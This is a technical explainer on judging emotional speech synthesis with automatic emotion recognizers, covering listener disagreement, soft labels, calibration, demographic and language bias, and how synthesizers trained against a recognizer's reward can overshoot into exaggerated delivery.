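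The advantage may disappear on single clips. Tsai, Lin and colleagues found in *Toward Human-Aligned Judgement of Speech Emotion Similarity* (2026) that when classifiers compared synthetic clips with a reference, their probabilities agreed with listeners less often (60% to 62%) than their embeddings did (66% to 71%). This is probably because the final layers also discard differences within an emotion. Two sad clips may both get a probability of 0.98 for "sad" even if only one has the reference's quiet restraint.

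A developer who wants to know whether a synthesizer can produce recognizable sadness should therefore probably use the labels, after checking that the classifier works on that synthesizer's speech. Neither labels nor similarities are accurate enough to pick the better of two sad clips without a listener.

### What averaging can repair

A score that agrees with listeners on only 65% of clips can still identify the better system. Suppose listeners prefer synthesizer A on 70 of every 100 sentences and B on the other 30. If the score is equally likely to be wrong whichever synthesizer listeners prefer, it will rate A higher on about 45 of the 70 and 11 of the 30, or 56 in all. It would rate A higher on most sentences in about 87% of 100-sentence tests and in almost all 1,000-sentence tests.

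The calculation changes if the errors favour one system. Suppose B clones the reference speaker more accurately, and this switches ten of those 56 sentences from A to B, leaving A ahead on only 46 sentences in 100. A longer test then makes the wrong result more likely. With 1,000 sentences, the score would almost always rank B first, even though listeners prefer A.

Developers can check for this bias by also measuring speaker similarity with embeddings from a model trained to tell voices apart. If one system leads on both speaker similarity and emotion similarity, its lead on emotion may just reflect a closer copy of the voice, and only a listening test can determine whether it does.

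## What do the scores miss when emotion is subtle or mixed?

Most recognizers learn from clips with a single emotion label, and most scores reward a single target emotion. Plenty of ordinary speech has no single clear emotion. The emotion may be weak, mixed with another or changing within the sentence, or listeners may simply disagree about it. "I'm sorry for your loss" could come out in any of these ways, and all four could produce the same votes from five listeners:

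| Clip | How it sounds | Why the votes might be 3 sad, 1 neutral, 1 calm |
|---|---|---|
| Weak emotion | Faintly sad | Two listeners miss the sadness |
| Mixed emotion | Sad and soothing at once | Each listener may choose only one emotion |
| Changing emotion | Flat at first, sad by the last word | Listeners give different weight to the beginning and the end |
| Disputed emotion | Slow and low | Listeners interpret the same slow voice differently |

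### What a majority label erases

The usual procedure turns these votes into the label "sad", as if all five listeners had agreed. For the weak clip, that label is at least correct, although it omits how weak the sadness is. For the other three, it omits the soothing tone, the change during the sentence, or the two listeners who heard something else.

Listeners often split their votes. Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026), in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, studied an acted Italian corpus of 6,902 clips, each with five votes. All five listeners agreed on only 26% of the clips. In 30%, the largest group, the winning emotion got exactly three votes, as in the example. In another 16%, no emotion got more than two.

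Listeners disagree about as much over typical podcast clips as over the example clip. In *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty*, Omidi and Hansen (2026) measured disagreement in MSP-Podcast with normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the votes are spread evenly over all nine categories. The example clip would score 0.43. The median was 0.44 in the training set and 0.48 in Test 2, the control set. Both medians are slightly inflated because they also counted the secondary emotions that listeners ticked.

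The choice of label affects which recognizer looks better. Training programs usually measure a classifier's error by *cross-entropy*:

cross-entropy = −Σ pᵢ × ln(qᵢ)

Here p is the label and q is the classifier's output. Suppose one classifier is confident that the example clip is sad, while another spreads its probability in the same proportions as the votes. Lower numbers are better:

| Output for sad, neutral and calm | Error against the majority label (1, 0, 0) | Error against the votes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |
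|---|---|---|
| Confident: 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.59 |
| Spread: 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.95 |

The confident classifier scores better than the spread one against the majority label but worse against the votes, because it gives almost no probability to what two of the five listeners heard. Even an output that matches the votes exactly has an error of 0.95, because the listeners disagreed. Subtracting 0.95 from each classifier's error against the votes gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0.64 for the confident classifier and 0 for the spread one.

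### Training on the votes

A *soft label* keeps the vote shares as the training target. Some researchers also smooth these shares, since a sixth listener might have chosen an emotion that nobody picked. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) adds 0.75 of a vote to each of four emotions before calculating the shares. If the fourth option were "happy", the example clip's target would become 0.47 sad, 0.22 neutral, 0.22 calm and 0.09 happy.

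Omidi and Hansen trained the same model on different labels for the podcast clips and compared its outputs with the listeners' votes on the main test set:

| Training target | Divergence from the votes | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1.672 | 28.7% |
| Vote shares | 0.851 | 28.4% |
| Vote shares, with 10% weight on secondary emotions | 0.809 | 29.2% |

Soft labels roughly halved the divergence but hardly changed how well the model identified the emotion listeners chose most often. Giordano and colleagues found a similar pattern with the Italian recordings, where the divergence fell from 1.223 to 0.510 and average recall stayed at about 73%. A developer who compared the models only on accuracy would see no reason to prefer the one trained on soft labels, even though its probabilities are much closer to what listeners report.

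Training on soft labels (vote shares) doesn't make ambiguous clips easier to classify. When Omidi and Hansen grouped clips by disagreement, macro-F1 for the model trained on majority labels fell from 32.7% in the group with the least disagreement to 14.5% in the group with the most. For the model trained on vote shares, it fell from 34.7% to 12.0%. Part of the drop comes from how the test defines the correct answer. In the Italian study, accuracy was 92% on unanimous clips but 48% on ties, where a fixed rule picks one of the equally popular emotions as correct.

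Many tests leave out clips whose emotion is subtle or mixed. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built partly to compare models with the full distribution of listeners' votes, yet it excludes the MSP-Podcast clips on which listeners reached no agreement. The remaining clips are probably clearer than the speech a monitoring system would encounter.

### What a probability of 0.94 means

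A classifier is *calibrated* if its probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, 60% of the clips to which it gives a 0.6 probability of being sad should be sad. When listeners disagree about the emotion, whether the classifier is calibrated depends on what counts as a sad clip.

Suppose 80% of people hear sadness in a certain kind of clip and 20% hear no particular emotion. If five people vote independently on each clip, the majority label will be "sad" for about 94% of the clips. A classifier perfectly calibrated to individual votes would give these clips a score of 0.80, but one perfectly calibrated to majority labels would give them 0.94, and a developer might conclude that almost everyone hears the sadness.

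Checking this kind of calibration takes many votes. If 60% of all listeners would call a clip sad, a panel of five has only about a 35% chance of splitting three to two in favour of sad. Small panels can still show whether a model is calibrated on average over thousands of clips, but they are too noisy to establish the right probability for one clip. The two studies of soft labels used only human recordings, so a developer would need new votes on synthetic clips to know whether the improvement holds for synthetic speech.

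### Can a classifier measure a blend?

Even perfect vote shares don't show whether listeners heard two emotions in a clip or disagreed about which one it expressed. This limits the mixed-emotion scores of Wang and colleagues, who use vote shares as the target proportions for a blend. For their CREMA-D test, they chose 772 clips whose majority vote differed from the dataset's own label and that had votes for more than two emotions besides neutral. The actors in these clips had not been asked to blend emotions, so a target of 40% happy, 30% sad and 30% surprised may reflect disagreement about a confusing performance rather than a mixture that any listener heard.

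Their two measures also fail to capture how much of each emotion a blend contains. Rank correlation compares only the order of the emotions. If the target is two thirds happy and one third sad, an output of 0.98 happy and 0.02 sad has the right order, although hardly anyone would call it a blend. The dominant-hit rate ignores every emotion except the main one.

The hit rate is also high when emotion control has almost no measurable effect. With IndexTTS2's built-in emotion control at its weakest setting, the average target probability was 0.045, barely above the 0.037 without any control. The rank correlation was 0.007, or essentially no agreement, but the hit rate was already 0.663. The best method on these clips reached a correlation of 0.399 and a hit rate of 0.789, only 0.126 above the built-in control's hit rate.

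The rank correlation did rise, from 0.007 to 0.291, as Wang and colleagues increased the built-in setting from 0.1 to 0.8, so emotion2vec's smaller probabilities probably carry some information about secondary emotions. But a classifier trained on single labels was never trained to recognize two emotions at once, and its second-highest probability may only show which emotion it could most easily have confused with the first. Listeners' judgments of emotion could have resolved this, but Wang and colleagues asked listeners only about naturalness and left perceived emotion to future work.

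A better test needs recordings of intentionally blended emotions. Lachmann, Israelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Not all Blends are Equal*, had 58 actors express pairs of emotions, either equally or with one stronger. The actors used their faces, bodies and vocal sounds such as laughs and groans, but no words. The researchers then trained recognizers on the intended proportions.

The best audio model identified exactly the right emotion or pair in 31% of clips of actors who were not in its training data, compared with 7% for always guessing the most common single emotion. It got the relative strengths of the two emotions right in only 8% of the blends, compared with 3% for always guessing the most common blend. People also find blends hard, and in an earlier experiment with some of the recordings, viewers who could see and hear the actors named both emotions correctly 43% of the time.

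Probabilities are also hard to convert into proportions. In *Foundation Model Embeddings Meet Blended Emotions*, Chapariniya, Farhadipour and colleagues (2026) built an audio-video system for the same dataset. The best cut-off for deciding whether a blend was equal or uneven ranged from 0.05 to 0.43, depending on which part of the data they tested. They attribute this to differences in how individuals express emotion. So the same pair of probabilities could mean an equal blend from one actor and an uneven one from another.

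These experiments used wordless sounds, so the exact figures may not apply to speech. But if models trained on deliberately blended emotions can rarely identify the stronger emotion, a developer has little reason to trust the emotion proportions from a classifier trained on single labels.

### Quiet states are often the hardest

*EmoNet-Voice* offers the most detailed evidence on which states recognizers miss. Schuhmann and colleagues tested seven models on its 40 categories, and the average rank correlations for some of them were:

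| State | Average correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| Teasing | 0.617 |
| Anger | 0.536 |
| Sadness | 0.461 |
| Affection | 0.325 |
| Contemplation | 0.219 |
| Contentment | 0.151 |
| Emotional numbness | 0.123 |
| Concentration | 0.118 |

Schuhmann and colleagues conclude that low-arousal states are harder to detect because they change the voice less. The lowest-ranked emotions in the table fit this explanation, but sadness, which is also usually low in arousal, ranked seventh of the 40, well ahead of elation (0.401). This may be partly because almost every emotion corpus includes sadness, while hardly any include concentration.

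The low figures may also be partly due to the clips or the ratings. The study inconsistently lists concentration both among the states on which experts agreed strongly and among those on which they disagreed. If the experts mostly agreed that the supposedly concentrated clips didn't sound concentrated, that could explain both the strong agreement and the low figures, because even a good model would get a low correlation when nearly all the ratings were zero.

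The 40 categories include neither "calm" nor "concern", so the study can't show how well recognizers detect these tones, which a hospital or a bank would often want. The closest categories are probably contentment and affection, and neither result is encouraging. The emotion2vec+ classifiers have to label a calm voice as neutral, sad or something else on their short list.

### Why pleasantness is harder to hear than energy

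Continuous scales seem to avoid some of these problems when emotion is weak. A regressor doesn't have to decide whether a voice is sad or neutral, and it can give a faintly sad clip a rating between the two. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, the audEERING regressor usually picked up the mild frustration that emotion2vec+ large mostly missed.

Valence is a weaker basis for a score because pitch and loudness reveal arousal but not valence. An excited voice is typically higher and louder whether the speaker is delighted or furious. *UDDETTS* (2025) presents a synthesizer whose users set arousal, dominance and valence directly. In its output, arousal and dominance correlated with pitch and energy, while valence correlated with a subtler cue, the balance of clear tone and noise in the voice.

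When the emotion in a voice is subtle or mixed, the words often make it clearer. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes a study of speeches in the Canadian House of Commons, in which one group of people rated transcripts and another rated videos. The two groups largely agreed on valence (how positive the speeches were), but their arousal ratings measured essentially different things, so the transcript was not enough to judge arousal.

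Regressors can use the same shortcut. Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, repeated, with a similar regressor, the test in which Wagner and colleagues had a synthesizer read podcast transcripts without emotion. The regressor's agreement with listeners' ratings of the original clips was:

| Scale | Original speech (CCC) | Flat reading of the same words (CCC) |
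|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 0.745 | 0.041 |
| Valence | 0.634 | 0.386 |

Nearly all the agreement on arousal disappeared with the original delivery, while more than half of the agreement on valence survived.

The regressor also handled wording crudely. In sentences about air travel, again read without emotion, adding a negation to a neutral statement lowered its average valence from 0.57 to 0.45. Negating a negative statement should have raised its valence, but didn't. Podcast clips with more negations tended to have slightly lower valence ratings, and the researchers suspect that the model had learned this pattern. A clinic's synthetic voice could therefore get a lower valence score for saying "We did not find a tumour", however warmly it spoke.

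### Where continuous scales fall short

An average rating can hide mixed emotion. Suppose listeners rate valence from 1 to 7, and a bittersweet clip gets two ratings of 2, two of 6 and one of 4. The average is 4, the same as for a clip that all five listeners find neutral. Omidi and Hansen's model predicts both an average and a variance for each scale, which could separate these two clips. But a high variance, like a split vote, could mean either that the clip mixes emotions or that listeners disagree about which emotion it expresses.

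A regressor that gives one rating per clip also can't show how emotion changes within an utterance. Nie and colleagues' word-by-word ratings can recover some of these changes, but the valence ratings may then follow the meaning of each word.

Calm speech is also rare in the data available for training regressors. In *EMOVOME* (2024), a corpus of spontaneous speech, raters labeled 244 recordings as having positive valence and high arousal, but only 12 as having positive valence and low arousal. Arousal tended to rise as speech became more positive or more negative. A regressor trained on similar data would have few examples of calm, pleasant voices to learn from.

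The scales therefore help most with weak emotion, and mainly when it changes how energetic the voice sounds. They can't show that a condolence sounds both sad and warm. To find that out, a developer would have to ask listeners to rate sadness and warmth separately, because neither a single vote nor a valence rating records the two separately.

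## Whose voices and which languages do the recognizers judge worse?

Two synthetic voices can say "I'm sorry for your loss" equally gently and still get different scores, because a recognizer's output depends on the voice as well as the delivery. The bias may be *unequal accuracy*, where the output matches listeners' judgments more closely for some voices than for others. It may be a *shifted score*, where one kind of voice scores higher than another for the same delivery. Or it may be *unequal false alarms*, where the recognizer wrongly detects an emotion such as anger more often in some voices.

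Even a small shift in scores can change which voice a company uses. Suppose a bank tests two voices for its bereavement line, and listeners find them equally calm. A regressor gives voice A an average arousal of 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and voice B an average of 3.8. Each voice's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 across clips. If the bank blocks every clip that scores above 4.0, it will block 11% of A's clips and 31% of B's. Anyone who saw only those percentages would conclude that B often sounds agitated, and might well drop it.

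### Gender gaps behind equal averages

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Emo-bias*, trained 96 recognizers, one for each combination of 16 ways of representing speech and six corpora. They included data2vec, the model that emotion2vec was trained to imitate, but not emotion2vec itself or the audEERING regressor. Overall F1 was higher for women's speech, usually by no more than a few points.

The gaps for single emotions were far larger. On BIIC-Podcast, a corpus of Taiwanese Mandarin, F1 for happiness was about 29 points higher for women, while F1 for neutral speech was about 25 points higher for men. The choice of encoder made little difference. Recognizers tended to do better on an emotion for the gender that expressed it more often in the training data, with correlations of 0.35 to 1.00 on acted corpora and 0.22 to 0.62 on podcasts.

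F1 can exaggerate this link because it also depends on how common an emotion is in the test data. Suppose a classifier finds 60% of happy clips and wrongly labels 10% of other clips as happy, for both women and men. If half of the women's test clips are happy but a fifth of the men's are, F1 is 0.71 for women and 0.60 for men.

A later experiment avoids this problem. Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *EMO-Debias*, changed the gender mix of the training clips and left the test clips alone. For some emotions, such as anger, they made men's clips outnumber women's, and for others, such as sadness, they did the reverse. They then measured how far apart men and women were in recall and in false alarms, combining the gaps for all eight emotions into one figure. The results on podcast clips were:

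| Imbalance in training | Macro-F1 | Gap in recall | Gap in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 1:10 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 1:40 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The gaps more than doubled while macro-F1 stayed almost the same. A developer who compared these classifiers only on their overall scores would not notice that one was much less fair. Balanced training still left an 8-point gap in recall, so unequal numbers of clips are only part of the cause.

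It is hard to say in general which gender the recognizers judge worse. *EMOVOME* cites an earlier test on MSP-Podcast in which agreement on arousal was 0.234 lower for women than for men, although classifiers trained on that corpus did about equally well for both. Results can conflict even on the same recordings. Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition*, found larger errors for women on sad CREMA-D clips, whereas Lin and colleagues had found F1 about 8 points higher for women on sadness in the same corpus, possibly because Ogunnubi and colleagues appear to have used the emotions the actors were told to express as labels, while Lin and colleagues used listeners' votes.

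Synthetic speech allows a more controlled comparison, because every voice can speak the same sentences. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) used one Google synthesizer to speak 120 sentences in ten styles and 24 voices that differed in apparent gender, age and accent. Of the ten encoders tested, emotion2vec separated the styles best, scoring 0.83 out of 1, but it also had the largest difference between male and female voices (0.052). Two commercial conversational systems, from OpenAI and Google, recognized the style 5 to 6 points more often in female voices.

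That design cannot show whether the recognizers or the synthesizer caused the difference, because the synthesizer's male voices may be less expressive. People checked a sample of the clips and mostly agreed on the styles, but the published agreement figure combines all the voices. A developer could settle the question by asking listeners to name the styles and comparing their accuracy on male and female voices.

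### Race, age, accent and speech disorders

There is less evidence on other groups. Ogunnubi and colleagues trained two classifiers on CREMA-D, then fitted a second model that predicted each classifier's errors from the speaker's sex, race, ethnicity and age, along with other features of the clip. Sex had the largest effect on happiness, where errors were larger for men. Race and ethnicity had weak effects on average.

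For anger and neutral speech, however, race had a larger effect than sex. Both classifiers made larger errors on anger for non-white speakers and on neutral speech for white speakers. The error measure combines missed anger with false alarms, so it does not show whether the classifiers labeled calm speakers as angry or failed to detect anger in angry ones. A company screening clips would need to know, because false alarms block suitable clips and missed anger lets unsuitable ones through. The same actors also seem to have been in both the training and test data, so the pattern may differ for unfamiliar voices.

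The classifiers made slightly larger errors on most emotions for speakers aged 20 to 35. This is weak evidence of how they would judge elderly voices, since few corpora contain any. *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (2025) cites a review of 92 datasets, only five of which included people aged 65 or over.

Shamsaie and Modarressi tested how accent affects comprehension, not emotion recognition. The OpenAI system answered 93.8% of questions correctly when the voice had a General American accent and 88.1% when it had a Mandarin accent. An emotion judge that relies partly on the words could have the same weakness, but the test does not show whether such a judge would mistake an accent for an emotion.

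The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) reports that standard datasets contain very little speech from people who stutter or have Parkinson's disease or dysarthria, a weakness of the muscles used for speaking. According to *Empowering Dysarthric Speech* (2024), dysarthria can remove the changes in pitch and intonation that usually signal emotion. A recognizer may therefore label an upset speaker neutral, and could do the same to a synthetic copy of that person's voice.

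### Why a high voice can seem agitated

Excitement and anger usually raise a speaker's pitch, but women's voices are typically higher than men's to begin with. *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages* (Geng, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in Mandarin, German and English recordings. Anger raised average pitch by 4.8 semitones over neutral speech, and happiness by 4.6. Gender and language accounted for 86% of the remaining variation, nearly all of it from gender.

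Suppose a man speaks calmly at 120 hertz and a woman at 200. Anger would raise his pitch by 4.8 semitones to about 158 hertz, still well below her calm pitch. A recognizer that used pitch without adjusting for each speaker's usual pitch would rate the calm woman as more agitated than the angry man.

Recognizers can learn to allow for a speaker's usual pitch, but probably only if their training data contains many kinds of voice in every emotion. Children are difficult to judge because their shorter vocal tracts change the pitch and resonances of the voice. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* describes children's speech as severely underrepresented. It also cites a survey of 66 open speech corpora, more than a third of which did not record the speakers' gender. Researchers cannot check those corpora for gender bias until they add that information.

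Recognizers can also judge some individual speakers worse than others for reasons unrelated to any group. *EMOVOME* mentions research in which different pretrained models largely agreed on which speakers were hard to judge. *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (2025) recommends measuring performance for each speaker. This is useful for synthetic speech because a company may use only two or three voices, and a recognizer that is fair to female voices on average may still misjudge the one the company chose.

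### When the language changes

Recognizers often do much worse in a language they were not trained on, and people lose less. Geng and colleagues trained one model on Mandarin speech and another on German, each with four emotions. They also tested six native speakers of each language, none of whom had learned the other one:

| Judge | Mandarin clips | German clips |
|---|---|---|
| Mandarin-trained model | 91.4% | 62.8% |
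| German-trained model | 52.2% | 98.9% |
| Chinese listeners | 79.5% | 73.3% |
| German listeners | 82.6% | 91.7% |

German listeners recognized the emotions in Mandarin at least as well as Chinese listeners did, so the sound must contain cues that people who don't know the language can use. The German-trained model did 30 points worse than the German listeners, most likely because of model error rather than real differences in expression.

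Chinese listeners were 18 points less accurate than German listeners on the German clips, and they often mistook happy speech for neutral. The Mandarin-trained model made the same mistake, which suggests that some happy German speech sounds neutral to someone used to Mandarin. But one male actor recorded all the German speech, so his way of speaking could also be the reason. The German listeners were also more accurate in all three languages, which may reflect the particular six people who took part.

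Mandarin is a tonal language, in which pitch distinguishes words. Geng and colleagues suggest that Mandarin speakers may need extra effort to express emotion through pitch. In their recordings, average pitch was highest for happiness in Mandarin but for anger in German. The German-trained model confused anger and happiness in Mandarin more often than people did, possibly because it had learned to associate the highest pitch with anger.

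Tone doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, however. *Learning Emotion-discriminative Representations for Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Speech Emotion Recognition* (Mi, Ma and Toda, 2026) tested classifiers on German without giving them any German emotion labels. Average recall was 85% after training on Mandarin but only 52% after training on English, which is much more closely related to German. This is probably because the Mandarin and German clips came from emotional speech databases, while the English ones came from the sitcom *Friends*. The German test set had just 38 clips, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a 33-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

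Tsai and colleagues' results also suggest that not every foreign language is harder for the recognizers. In their matching task with randomly chosen clips, emotion2vec+ large was right 66% of the time on Russian, slightly more often than on acted English dialogues.

Training a recognizer on several languages helps when the target language has no labelled data. Across nine pairs of languages, Mi and colleagues raised average recall from 59% with one training language to 73% with several. Recall reached 82% when they also trained the model to group clips by emotion across languages and to suppress information about the speaker. Training on the target language itself gave 92%.

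For continuous ratings, a modest amount of local data may be enough. Halmai and Gosztolya (2026), in *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, trained a regressor on about 100 hours of English podcasts, adapted it with small amounts of Taiwanese Mandarin, and compared it with one trained on about 100 hours of Mandarin:

| Scale | Agreement after 100 hours of Mandarin (CCC) | Agreement after English plus some Mandarin (CCC) |
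|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 0.554 | 0.548 (10 hours) |
| Valence | 0.271 | 0.274 (20 hours) |
| Dominance | 0.087 | 0.112 (10 hours) |

Adaptation matched the local model, but both performed poorly on valence and dominance. Even with 100 hours of Mandarin, agreement on valence was less than half of what the audEERING regressor reached on English podcasts. Halmai and Gosztolya suspect that the encoder's mostly English pretraining is the cause, and suggest that label errors may have contributed to the very low dominance figures. A developer could therefore use such a regressor to compare how energetic two Mandarin voices sound, but should not rely on it to judge which sounds more pleasant.

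Labeling the twenty hours also took a lot of work, because three to five people rated each of the 9,747 clips. Many languages have nothing close to that much rated speech. The Urdu corpus that Mi and colleagues used for training, for example, has 400 clips.

### Listeners disagree by age, sex and background

The listeners' ratings that all these comparisons use as the standard vary with who is listening. Lorenzo-Trueba, Valentini-Botinhao and colleagues (*Misperceptions of the emotional content of natural and vocoded speech*, 2017) collected 91,000 judgments from 414 Japanese listeners, who named the emotion in an actress's recordings and rated its strength from 1 to 5. Women were 1 point more accurate than men and rated strength 0.1 higher. Younger listeners were 4 points more accurate than older ones and rated strength 0.3 higher. The widest accuracy gap, 12 points, was between younger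 women and older men.

The researchers mixed the recordings with car noise, which tends to trouble older people more, so the age gap may be smaller in a quiet room. Still, a recognizer trained on young people's ratings will probably rate emotions as stronger than older customers would. This may apply to parts of MSP-Podcast, since students took over its labelling.

Raters' backgrounds also affect their judgments. *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026) found that listeners gave higher ratings for similarity of voice and accent to speakers who shared their own accent. They also rated those speakers as more natural, but only when the test included synthetic speech. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that outsiders reported too much disgust in tweets with many features of African American Vernacular English, while members of the community reported more of every other emotion. If outsiders label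 a corpus, a recognizer trained on it can reproduce their misreadings and still score well on a test that the same outsiders labelled.

A developer should therefore choose listeners who resemble the people who will hear the voice. For a Mandarin helpline, Mandarin speakers should judge the voice, even if German listeners more often identify the emotion the actors intended.

### What the corrections cost

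Developers who can retrain a recognizer have several options. In the *EMO-Debias* experiments, Lin and colleagues compared 13 of them on podcast clips with a gender imbalance of 1:20. Four of them show the range of results:

| Method | Macro-F1 | Gap in recall | Gap in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Give underrepresented clips more weight | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
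| Discard clips until the genders balance | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Focus on the group with the largest error, adjusted for its size | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Suppress information about gender | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

Reweighting more than halved both gaps but lowered macro-F1 by 6 points on these clips. On CREMA-D it didn't lower macro-F1, but it narrowed the gaps less. Suppressing gender information made the gaps much wider, even though men and women then received each label at more similar rates overall. All four methods need gender labels. The smallest recall gap achieved without gender labels was 0.18, hardly better than with no mitigation.

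*CO-VADA* (2025) proposes using software to convert training clips into other speakers' voices while keeping the emotion, so that the classifier can no longer use the type of voice as a clue. The method depends on the conversion leaving the emotion intact, which developers would have to check with listeners.

Shamsaie and Modarressi instead added a small trainable module to an existing encoder to separate information about words, voice and style. The module cut the gender gap in recall on CREMA-D from 4.4 to 1.8 points, and the gap in agreement on valence on MSP-Podcast from 0.07 to 0.03. It needs training clips labelled for all three properties. Any change to the recognizer also means that its scores can't be compared with those other developers have published.

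*Per-voice baselines* work with an unchanged recognizer. The bank has each voice read neutral announcements and subtracts that voice's average neutral rating from its later ratings. If the neutral averages are 3.9 for A and 4.2 for B, both voices' condolences score −0.4. With a threshold of 0.1 above the baseline, the bank blocks 11% of the clips from each voice.

This is easier with synthetic voices than with people, because a synthesizer can produce as many neutral clips as the bank wants. With ten clips per voice, the estimated difference between the baselines has a standard error of about 0.18, more than half of the 0.3 points the bank wants to correct. With 100 clips per voice, the standard error is below 0.06.

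The greater risk is that a baseline hides a real fault. If B says everything too briskly, its neutral announcements will be brisk too, and subtracting their average rating will hide the briskness. Listeners first have to confirm that the neutral clips from both voices sound equally neutral. A baseline also corrects only a constant shift. If real agitation adds a full point to A's rating but only half a point to B's, the bank will still miss more of B's bad clips.

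*Group-wise calibration* sets a separate threshold for each group of voices so that suitable clips are equally likely to pass in every group. With 400 suitable clips per group and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. Covering all 24 combinations of gender, age and accent in Shamsaie and Modarressi's test would take 9,600 clips. If five people each spent 24 seconds judging every clip, the listening alone would take 320 hours. Calibrating the bank's two voices individually would take about 27 hours.

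## What does a synthesizer learn when it is trained to please a recognizer?

The synthesizer learns to make the target emotion easier for the recognizer to identify. Listeners often find the emotion clearer too. But the recognizer's score can keep rising after the delivery is strong enough for a person, and the synthesizer can also raise it by adding sounds nobody asked for, such as a laugh. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when training raises the reward without improving the quality the developer wanted to measure.

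### Three ways to train on a score

Suppose a developer wants a synthesizer to say "The scan is clear" happily and uses a classifier as the reward model. The classifier scores each attempt, but there is no recording of the right delivery to copy. The training program has to find which changes to the synthesizer would raise the score.

The oldest route is the *policy gradient*. Liu, Sisman and Li (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Emotional Text-to-Speech Synthesis with Improved Emotion Discriminability*, used it for i-ETTS, which they believed to be the first emotional synthesizer trained by reinforcement learning. The synthesizer produces 20 clips, and a classifier gives each one a probability for its target emotion. The reward is the share of clips above one half:

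R = (number of clips with p(target) > 0.5) ÷ 20

If 14 clips pass, the reward is 0.7. The program then moves the synthesizer's parameters θ in the direction

R × ∇ log P(clip | text; θ)

where ∇ log P is the change that would make the same clip more likely next time. Successful batches therefore have more influence than unsuccessful ones. The signal is coarse, because the six clips that failed share the same reward of 0.7 with the 14 that passed.

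Liu and colleagues warned that a synthesizer trained from scratch on a recognizer's reward might reach a high reward in "an unexpected way" and sound unnatural. They therefore trained it on human recordings first, then alternated between updates that raised the reward and updates that pulled the output back towards the recordings.

Li and colleagues trained EMORL-TTS with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which credits each clip separately. The synthesizer produces 16 versions of each sentence, and each version's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average. The emotion part of the reward is +5 if the classifier picks the target emotion and −1 if it doesn't. If 12 versions succeed, the average is 3.5, so each success has an advantage of +1.5 and each failure −4.5. Training makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely. Once all 16 succeed, this part of the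 reward gives every version an advantage of zero and stops changing how the synthesizer says that sentence.

GRPO also limits how much the synthesizer can change. It caps how much one update can change the probability of a clip, and it adds a penalty that grows as the synthesizer drifts from its state before reward training. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and current output probabilities, multiplied by a strength β.

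The third route, *differentiable reward optimization* or DiffRO, replaces trial and error with a direct calculation. Gao and colleagues developed it at Alibaba, and Du and colleagues used it in CosyVoice 3. The reward model reads speech tokens instead of audio. A synthesizer normally picks one token at each step, and because a pick is all or nothing, the program can't calculate how slightly different probabilities would have changed the reward. DiffRO uses a technique called Gumbel-softmax, which substitutes a randomized blend of tokens that varies smoothly with their probabilities. The program can then trace the reward back through the reward model and work out which tokens should become more likely at each step. For emotion, it maximizes

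log p(target emotion | tokens) + log p(correct words | tokens) − β × KL divergence

Gao and colleagues set β to 0.1.

The successor to CosyVoice 3, described in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026), combines the second and third routes by using GRPO and applying DiffRO only to versions that scored at least their group's average. Its listed rewards cover correct words, duration, variety and natural prosody, with dialect added later, but not emotion categories. The first phase also leaves out examples with style instructions to avoid altering qualities the reward doesn't measure.

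### Why exaggeration raises the reward

A small invented model shows how training can overshoot. Let m be the amount by which training has shifted the synthesizer's expressiveness, with 0 for the original delivery and 1 for the delivery listeners like best. Suppose the classifier's probability for "happy" is σ(2m − 1), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The reward is the logarithm of this probability. The penalty for drifting is β × m² ÷ 2, which is β times the KL divergence between two bell curves of equal width whose centres lie m standard deviations apart. Training then maximizes

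J(m) = ln σ(2m − 1) − β × m² ÷ 2

| Shift m | Probability of "happy" | J with β = 0.1 | J with β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 0.27 | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 1 (listeners' favourite) | 0.73 | −0.36 | −0.32 |
| 1.7 | 0.92 | −0.23 | −0.10 |
| 2.65 | 0.99 | −0.36 | −0.05 |

The maximum lies where a little more expressiveness adds exactly as much to the reward as it adds to the penalty:

2 × (1 − σ(2m − 1)) = β × m

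The two sides balance at about 1.7 when β is 0.1 and at about 2.65 when β is 0.01. Both values are well past 1 because the formula doesn't include the listeners' preference. A β of about 0.54 would stop training at 1, but a developer could find that value only by asking listeners.

This is only an illustration, and real delivery doesn't vary along a single scale. The overshoot occurs if the classifier's probability keeps rising as the delivery gets stronger, which is plausible for a classifier trained on acted speech. If a classifier gave theatrical readings a lower probability, the reward would peak on its own.

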